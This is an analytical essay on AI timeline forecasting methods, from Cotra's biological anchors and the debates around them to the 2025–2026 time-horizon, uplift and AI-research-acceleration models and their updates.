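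In a 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives Cotra credit on the question of paradigms. AI has improved mainly through larger training runs and better algorithms, and researchers can express the algorithmic gains as a multiple of compute. Alexander had understood Yudkowsky to predict an advance that would not fit this description, and none had appeared.

Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-style networks has also fared poorly, since models of the same family have far surpassed GPT-4. His exact claim remains untested because nobody has trained the brain-sized version he described, and later systems use additional training methods.

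Critics of the retrospective replied that reasoning models were just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because a developer can improve their results without a proportionally larger training run. Alexander thought this shift was relevant but too small to be a new paradigm, and others argued that the extra compute used to answer soon becomes too expensive to change the long-term trend. The critics have a point about the model, which counts only training compute. But reasoning models are still large networks trained by gradient descent, and they arrived four years after the forecast, which was already falling behind because of its estimate of algorithmic progress.

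That error gives each side some support. It helps Yudkowsky's case because it concerned the growth of knowledge, which he had called impossible to graph. It helps the other side because later researchers measured that growth, at least roughly, so one person's bad estimate doesn't show that nobody can estimate it.

Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with reasoning correctly about the direction of the error. Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected, or it would be slow and researchers would find something better before 2050. Both possibilities lead to an earlier date, and the evidence so far favours the first.

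This reasoning has a worse record than its recent success suggests. Applied in 1988, it would have implied that AGI would arrive before Moravec's date of 2010, either because his hardware estimate was enough or because somebody would find a method that needed less compute. Neither happened. Yudkowsky raised this objection in his own dialogue and gave it some weight, recalling that he had once worn a "Singularity 2005" T-shirt. The argument requires an estimate of how quickly researchers find new methods, a rate he said nobody could graph.

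Yudkowsky's forecast is also hard to score. In the dialogue, he declined to name a median year and said only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), notes that Yudkowsky rarely gave numbers, apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030. He was closer than Cotra on the direction, but unlike her, he didn't publish a full distribution that anyone could check.

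### The dispute over the method in 2026

Alexander defended the anchors by saying that the high and low ones cancelled out. Critics replied that rough guesses can combine into a useful estimate only when each guess is reasonable. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the error in their product is typically √5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of less than five. But if one factor is meaningless, the product is too. They saw the evolution anchor as a warning of this problem, since its total came mostly from the nervous systems of tiny worms, which seemed to have little to do with human intelligence. They thought this made the other numbers from the same process less trustworthy too, whether or not they happened to balance.

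But a mixture, unlike a product, limits the damage a bad component can do. If the evolution hypothesis is worthless, it misplaces at most the 10% of probability Cotra gave it. Including irrelevant worms in the evolution total makes it a looser upper limit, but the limit still holds if a rerun of evolution would work. The objection is stronger against the estimate of the brain's speed, because most of the components use it. If that estimate has no bearing on the compute AI needs, changing the weights can't fix the forecast.

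Another complaint was that users could get almost any date they liked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who regards his own work as building on Cotra's, changed the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should take the model seriously if it could give 2030 as easily as 2050, and suspected people started with an intuition and looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed they still played a central part. Karnofsky had given earlier evidence of this flexibility in 2021, when he said he knew several people whose reading of the report gave medians of 15 years or less, while his own was 40.

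Yudkowsky had suggested that the 2050 median merely followed "Platt's law", the joke that AI forecasts always put the breakthrough 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that people using the framework reach a variety of answers. This shows that the framework doesn't force anyone to say 30 years, but it also means that most of the information in a forecast comes from the person choosing the inputs. The model can show which input two people disagree about, which is useful only if they then look for evidence on it.

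The argument over Open Philanthropy's conduct is partly separate. Yudkowsky held that sponsoring and citing the report reflected badly on the organisation, because his objections had been available at the time and had made no difference. Others answered that the report stated its uncertainty, mentioned advisers with shorter timelines, and shifted the views of some readers who had expected TAI much later or not at all. Within two years, Cotra also moved her own median ten years earlier. Whether the report improved decisions depends on what its readers would otherwise have believed, so it cannot be judged by the accuracy of the report's median.

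The arrival of TAI might not settle whether the right hypothesis was on the list. If a run of 10²⁹ FLOP succeeded with a technique unknown in 2020, Cotra could use her broad reading to count it towards one of the lower-compute hypotheses, and Yudkowsky could call it the change of method he had predicted. To decide between them, somebody would have to find out how much compute the same result would have taken with 2020 methods, and nobody would have much reason to pay for that experiment.

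## How later forecasts revised or replaced the mixture

Cotra revised her hypotheses within two years of the draft. Some later forecasters merged them into one distribution and others dropped the biological comparisons, but forecasts in 2025 and 2026 again used weighted lists, with different hypotheses.

### Cotra's 2022 update

In 2022 Cotra estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. Her earlier estimate for 2036 was 15%, so the odds for that year had tripled, from about 0.18 to 0.54.

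The first change she listed was to the target. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because the systems that did so would quickly help to build the rest. If the field were ten years from producing an AI scientist, for example, AI systems that made its work ten times faster would cut that to one year.

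This lower bar also changed her view of horizon length. She had expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and she had seen little evidence that researchers could train this ability without a lot of compute. A model that only has to speed up AI research might not need this ability, since it could work close to its training data, and there is a great deal of code to train on.

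She therefore added an anchor called "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its effective horizon is about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the short-horizon hypothesis. Her formula makes compute proportional to horizon length, so the new anchor is about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) lower, near 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers could add other kinds of training, as long as these used much less compute than the language modelling.

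Cotra also made changes that affected every hypothesis. She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, so she multiplied her estimate by nearly ten (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). She concluded that simple trend lines for spending and research were too conservative, because profitable AI would attract investment and AI might do some of the research.

| Change | What it altered | Effect on the date |
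|---|---|---|
| Lower bar for TAI | The target, and so model size and horizon | Earlier |
| Less need for efficient learning | Weight on short horizons | Earlier |
| GPT-N anchor | The list of hypotheses | Earlier |
| Spending and research respond to AI progress | Shared inputs | Earlier |
| Two more years of successful scaling | Confidence that scaling works | Slightly earlier |
| Compute per dollar | Shared input | Earlier |
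| Chinchilla result | Data needed for a model of a given size | Later |

Judging by the approximate curves used earlier for the mixture, moving 20 percentage points from the medium horizon to GPT-N would lower the median requirement by about one order of magnitude. The correction to compute per dollar has an effect of about the same size, equivalent to two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth. At that rate, the 12-year shift from 2052 to 2040 corresponds to nearly five orders of magnitude, so these two changes cannot explain most of it. The lower bar and AI-assisted research probably account for much of the remainder, though Cotra's new dates were personal judgements, not the output of a rerun model.

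Readers found it odd that Cotra's new probabilities imply a 3.75% chance of TAI per year between 2036 and 2040, then only 1% per year until 2050. Cotra replied that developers could raise spending quickly while it was low, but could not keep doing so once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars, though she was not sure exactly how this would work out. One reader answered that her numbers made sense only if the slowdown was fairly certain to come close to 2040, and that allowing for uncertainty about its timing would make the yearly probability fall more gradually.

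### Why Chinchilla lengthened her forecast

DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments tested how to divide a training budget between a larger network and more data. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. With about the same compute, it outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model with four times as many parameters that was trained on less than a quarter of the data. The best amount of data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Cotra had assumed that it grew with the 0.8 power of the number of parameters.

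A discovery that makes training more efficient should bring TAI closer, and some readers were puzzled that Cotra drew the opposite conclusion. Her reasoning follows from the order of the calculation. She first fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain, then asks how much data a model of that size needs. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, her constants give about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, while 20 per parameter gives 6 × 10¹⁵. The requirement rises ninefold, which almost exactly cancels her correction to compute per dollar. (The increase is smaller than the 2.9 OOMs that come from changing the exponent alone, because the multiplier in front also falls, from 1,700 to about 20.)

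Starting from a level of performance gives the opposite answer. Chinchilla reached a given level with less compute than earlier models, so if TAI corresponds to a fixed level, the discovery reduces the compute needed to reach it. One reader added that the brain may be a poor guide to the right model size. An animal can get more data only by living longer or processing experience faster, and both have drawbacks, so brains may have evolved to be large for the amount of data they learn from. A smaller network trained on more data could then do as well.

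The second approach seems better for judging when somebody could build TAI, because developers care about performance and can choose any network size. Cotra's reading makes sense only if you trust the brain comparison more than the record of what networks of different sizes can do.

### Davidson's single distribution

Davidson's 2023 model replaced the six hypotheses with one broad distribution for the training compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks. Its median of 10³⁶ FLOP is close to the 10³⁵·² implied by Cotra's mixture, and Davidson drew on her report in choosing the median. Because the model has no hypothesis weights, a user who thinks long horizons are unnecessary shifts the whole distribution toward lower compute.

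Merging the hypotheses into a single curve loses some information. In Cotra's list, a finding about horizon length changes some components but not the compute total for the evolution hypothesis. A single curve has no separate components to revise, and it cannot have a different limit on algorithmic progress for each hypothesis.

Davidson's approach let him represent AI that can already do part of the work. His model has a compute threshold for each share of tasks, so AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks well before it can automate all of them. Automated tasks include research on chips and algorithms. That research improves the hardware and software available for the next AI system, which automates more tasks and speeds up research again.

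A simplified calculation shows why automation speeds up research mostly once few tasks are left for humans. Suppose AI does a share a of research tasks at negligible cost, and human researchers spread out over the rest. They can then complete 1/(1 − a) times as much research. Automating 20% of the tasks raises output by only 25%, while automating 90% raises it tenfold. Davidson's full model also accounts for tasks that hold up others and for research becoming harder as the easiest improvements run out. He estimated that going from 20% to 100% automation would most likely take a few years.

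The gap between the thresholds for partial and full automation adds a new source of uncertainty. If full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is wide, partial automation starts early and has longer to speed up progress, so full automation comes sooner. If the gap is narrow, full automation comes later and the transition is more sudden. Cotra's model did not include this gap. Its growth rates did not depend on what AI could do, so raising or lowering the compute requirement had no effect on the rate of progress toward it.

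### Deriving the requirement from prediction errors

Matthew Barnett used a different method in 2023, which he and colleagues at Epoch AI developed into the Direct Approach. It estimates how good a language model must become before a person can no longer distinguish its work from a human expert's, and it does not use the brain's computing speed.

Language models learn to predict text, and their average error per token (the loss) falls in a regular way as compute increases. DeepMind fitted this formula to the Chinchilla experiments:

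loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms add up to the model's excess error, ε, and shrink as the model and its data grow.

The excess error, ε, also measures how easily a judge could identify the model's text. A perfect judge gains ε units of evidence per token on average, so the judge needs ln(10)/ε tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1. With the best split between parameters and data, 10²⁴ FLOP gives an ε of 0.22, and the judge needs about 10 tokens, compared with about 87 at 10³⁰ FLOP. People are much less perceptive than a perfect judge, so Barnett multiplied the number of tokens by a slowdown factor.

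The last step is to choose how long the text must be. If experts cannot distinguish a model's paper-length text from a real scientific paper, the model can presumably do the work that goes into writing one. The compute used to train such a model would then be enough for that work, but it may not be necessary, since a system might do excellent research while writing nothing like a human. The method therefore gives a soft upper bound on the compute required, as Karnofsky thought the biological anchors did.

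For a paper of about 7,000 tokens and odds of 10 to 1, the formula gives:

| Text a human judge needs, compared with a perfect one | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 10⁴²·⁴ |
| 10 times as much | 10³⁵·⁹ |
| 100 times as much | 10²⁹·⁴ |

The Direct Approach removes the disagreement about brains, but its compute requirement depends far more heavily on task length than Cotra's does on horizon length. Because excess error falls so slowly with compute, a tenfold change in either task length or the slowdown factor changes the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold change in horizon length changes it by only one. The slowdown factor is poorly known, and changing it from 1 to 100 moves the Direct Approach's requirement by 13 orders of magnitude, as much as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution medians.

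The constants add further uncertainty. Epoch researchers refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024, and their values lower the figures in the three rows by about two to four orders of magnitude. All of these figures also extrapolate the formula far beyond the experiments behind it, which stopped below 10²⁴ FLOP. Still, researchers can correct the scaling law with measurements as training runs grow, and they could test the slowdown factor by giving people text to judge, whereas they have no comparable way to check estimates of the amount of computation in ancient worms.

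### The 2023 dialogue

In November 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil held a written dialogue on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality. They compared their forecasts of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

All three were familiar with compute-based models, but they spent little of the discussion on biological anchors. Kokotajlo expected companies to turn large language models into agents that work on long tasks, and thought more training and a few more years would overcome every obstacle he saw. Erdil expected many obstacles that nobody could list in advance, and doubted that skill on benchmarks would carry over to the unfamiliar situations in real jobs. Cotra's view was in between. She took seriously the possibility that AI would soon accelerate its own development,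 but thought models still could not learn much during one long task.

They also discussed whether TAI would come while spending on training runs was still rising rapidly or after that growth had run out. The answer depends on how many more OOMs TAI needs, which helps explain how a disagreement about a few missing abilities could separate the medians by 36 years.

Forecasters still disputed horizon length, but by 2023 they could study the length of tasks that AI completed instead of guessing how much experience training would need. The next group of forecasts was based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate.

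### Weights on growth curves in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The team later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

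A separate timelines forecast accompanied the scenario and estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is a system that can do the coding work of the best engineers at an AI company much faster and more cheaply. One method extended the trend in time horizons until they were long enough for this milestone. The other estimated when AI would master a hard set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work.

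The time-horizon method contained a mixture of growth curves. The forecasters gave 45% to 50% weight to exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time. They gave 40% to 45% to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and about 10% to slower growth. Each simulation drew one of these curves, just as each draw from Cotra's mixture used one anchor.

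The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long criticism in 2025. Much of it concerned the faster curve, which had a large influence on the early dates but, in titotal's view, little support from theory or data. The curve also has a peculiar mathematical property. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 90% as long, infinitely many doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

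If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The next table shows the time to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from a realistic starting point and an absurd one.

| Starting horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| One millionth of a second | 176 months | 44 months |

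Under the faster curve, starting with a horizon 900 million times shorter delays the predicted date by only 16 months. A forecast that puts over 40% of its weight on this curve therefore depends much less on AI's measured abilities than it seems to.

There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration. A person who can do a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings of the time horizon may require fewer new skills than early ones, and a system that could handle tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. This argument supports a curve that eventually bends upward, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time or that the acceleration has already begun.

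The mixture was also less balanced than Cotra's. Her lifetime and evolution hypotheses lay on opposite sides of the middle, so moderate errors in their weights partly cancelled. In this mixture, the fast curve had four times the weight of the slow one, and taking weight from it would move the median later with nothing to offset this.

Lifland promised changes in response to the criticism. He had already distrusted the model enough to set his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028.

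### A parameter in place of the weights

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the earlier forecast with a single model of progress up to and beyond the automation of AI research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it projected a smaller speed-up from AI before that point.

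Like Cotra's, the model has a compute requirement, but it derives it from time horizons instead of biology. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, estimates how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes, and adds up the compute for the remaining doublings. Effective compute grows with investment and research, and AI contributes a rising share of the research.

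The choice between growth curves becomes a number, the doubling difficulty growth factor. At 1, every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute. Below 1, each is easier than the last, and above 1, each is harder. If the next doubling takes c OOMs of effective compute and the factor is d, then n doublings take

c × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹)

A forecaster can give d a range of values, including ones close to 1, whereas the old mixture jumped from one curve to another. This improves on the mixture in the same way that a smooth distribution for horizon length would have improved on Cotra's three bands.

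The first update was the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). In it, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and of the horizon that an Automated Coder needs (at an 80% success rate) from three years to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland cut the doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

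The next table shows how the factor interacts with these inputs. It assumes a starting 80% horizon of one hour, 2,000 working hours per year, and steady growth in effective compute.

| Growth factor | Doubling in 5.5 months, three-year horizon needed | Doubling in 4 months, one-year horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.0 | 5.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.1 | 10.6 years | 6.1 years |

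Changing the factor from 0.9 to 1.1 roughly triples the wait in both columns. The range is wider in the full model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. One reader who set it to exactly 1 got 2042. The dates vary so much because compute growth slows later on, as it did in Cotra's model.

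Cotra's forecasts for the next decade depended on the weight given to short-horizon hypotheses. The AI Futures Model depended instead on whether long tasks become easier to learn as AI improves, which is a similar question about whether skill at short tasks extends to long ones. Replacing weights with a continuous parameter made the assumption easier to see and adjust but added no evidence about the right value.

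METR responded with a model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and is based on direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up researchers. METR argues that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the growth factor.

The measurements were also becoming less reliable for the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra had joined METR, reviews her January forecast that the best 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks of that forecast, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Cotra's forecast looked too conservative, but data this noisy could hardly show whether doublings were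 getting easier.

### The three anchors of August 2026

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project gave time horizons a smaller role in its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The forecasters added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and each combined the three in a weighted mixture.

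One new method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. The other new method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They give uplift the most weight because its value at the Automated Coder milestone is clearer and its growth seems closer to exponential.

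A simple version of the uplift method uses Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift was 2x, that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x uplift. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

| Inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.04x now | Spring 2030 |
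| Uplift is 4x now | Autumn 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Milestone is at 32x | September 2028 |

These alternatives all come from the update. The lowest, 1.04x, is the bottom of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, and 4x is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic employees. The dates differ by about two and a half years, far less than the two-decade difference that the growth factor could produce.

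This stability comes partly from assuming that the trend stays exponential, and the evidence for that trend is limited. Employees' estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant bias would not affect the doubling time much, as the forecasters point out, but a change in who was asked could.

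The August forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The weights in this mixture apply to three methods of estimating one quantity, the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, whereas Cotra's applied to rival hypotheses. The three methods therefore fit Roodman's idea of repeated measurements much better than Cotra's hypotheses did. If the methods' errors were independent, agreement between them would justify a narrower forecast than averaging gives.

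The AI Futures Project reports that all three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident than the mixture. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results, but he chose all of them himself, and the team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views. The methods also share one model of how effective compute grows, so a mistake in that model would move all three dates together. A small increase in confidence therefore seems about right.

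When the components agree this closely, their weights barely affect the combined forecast. The forecasters differ because they adjusted the model's results in different ways. Lifland lengthened the forecast to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. These adjustments resemble Cotra's remainder, except that the forecasters make them after running the model. They also explain the long tails in the table.

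### The November 2026 update

The newest forecast appeared on 10 November, less than three months later. It was a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7x.

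Their own model had considered this very unlikely, and even Kokotajlo's version gave it less than a 4% chance. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At this milestone, which comes after the Automated Coder, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the researcher milestone a 50% chance before 2029.

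| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with 1.7x acceleration in November | February 2027 |
| Linear extension of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

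The first row uses a form of Bayesian updating. The forecasters run the model with many parameter settings, discard the runs that do not match the new observation, and take the median of the rest. The remaining runs come from the extreme end of the original distribution, so the result depends heavily on parameter values that the forecasters had thought improbable and had little reason to estimate carefully. Also conditioning on a 1.2x acceleration in May makes the prediction later.

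Filtering also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters is correct. When an observation has a probability below 4% under the model, the model's structure may be wrong rather than its parameters. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations and reached no firm conclusion.

The observation is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3x and 3x, which puts AI's contribution at about 1.2x to 2.4x if the 80% share is right. The bottom of that range would mean no increase since May. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its central figure.

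Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, objected that forecasters were updating too quickly. Tadepalli's main complaint in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) is that the evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that surpasses experts in almost every field, because other fields may require data that is slow to collect. Erdil had raised a similar doubt in 2023, and faster progress inside an AI company does little to resolve it.

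Tadepalli also thinks extra compute for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution may be smaller than 1.7x, and part of the recent speed-up would depend on how long the company can keep expanding its chip supply.
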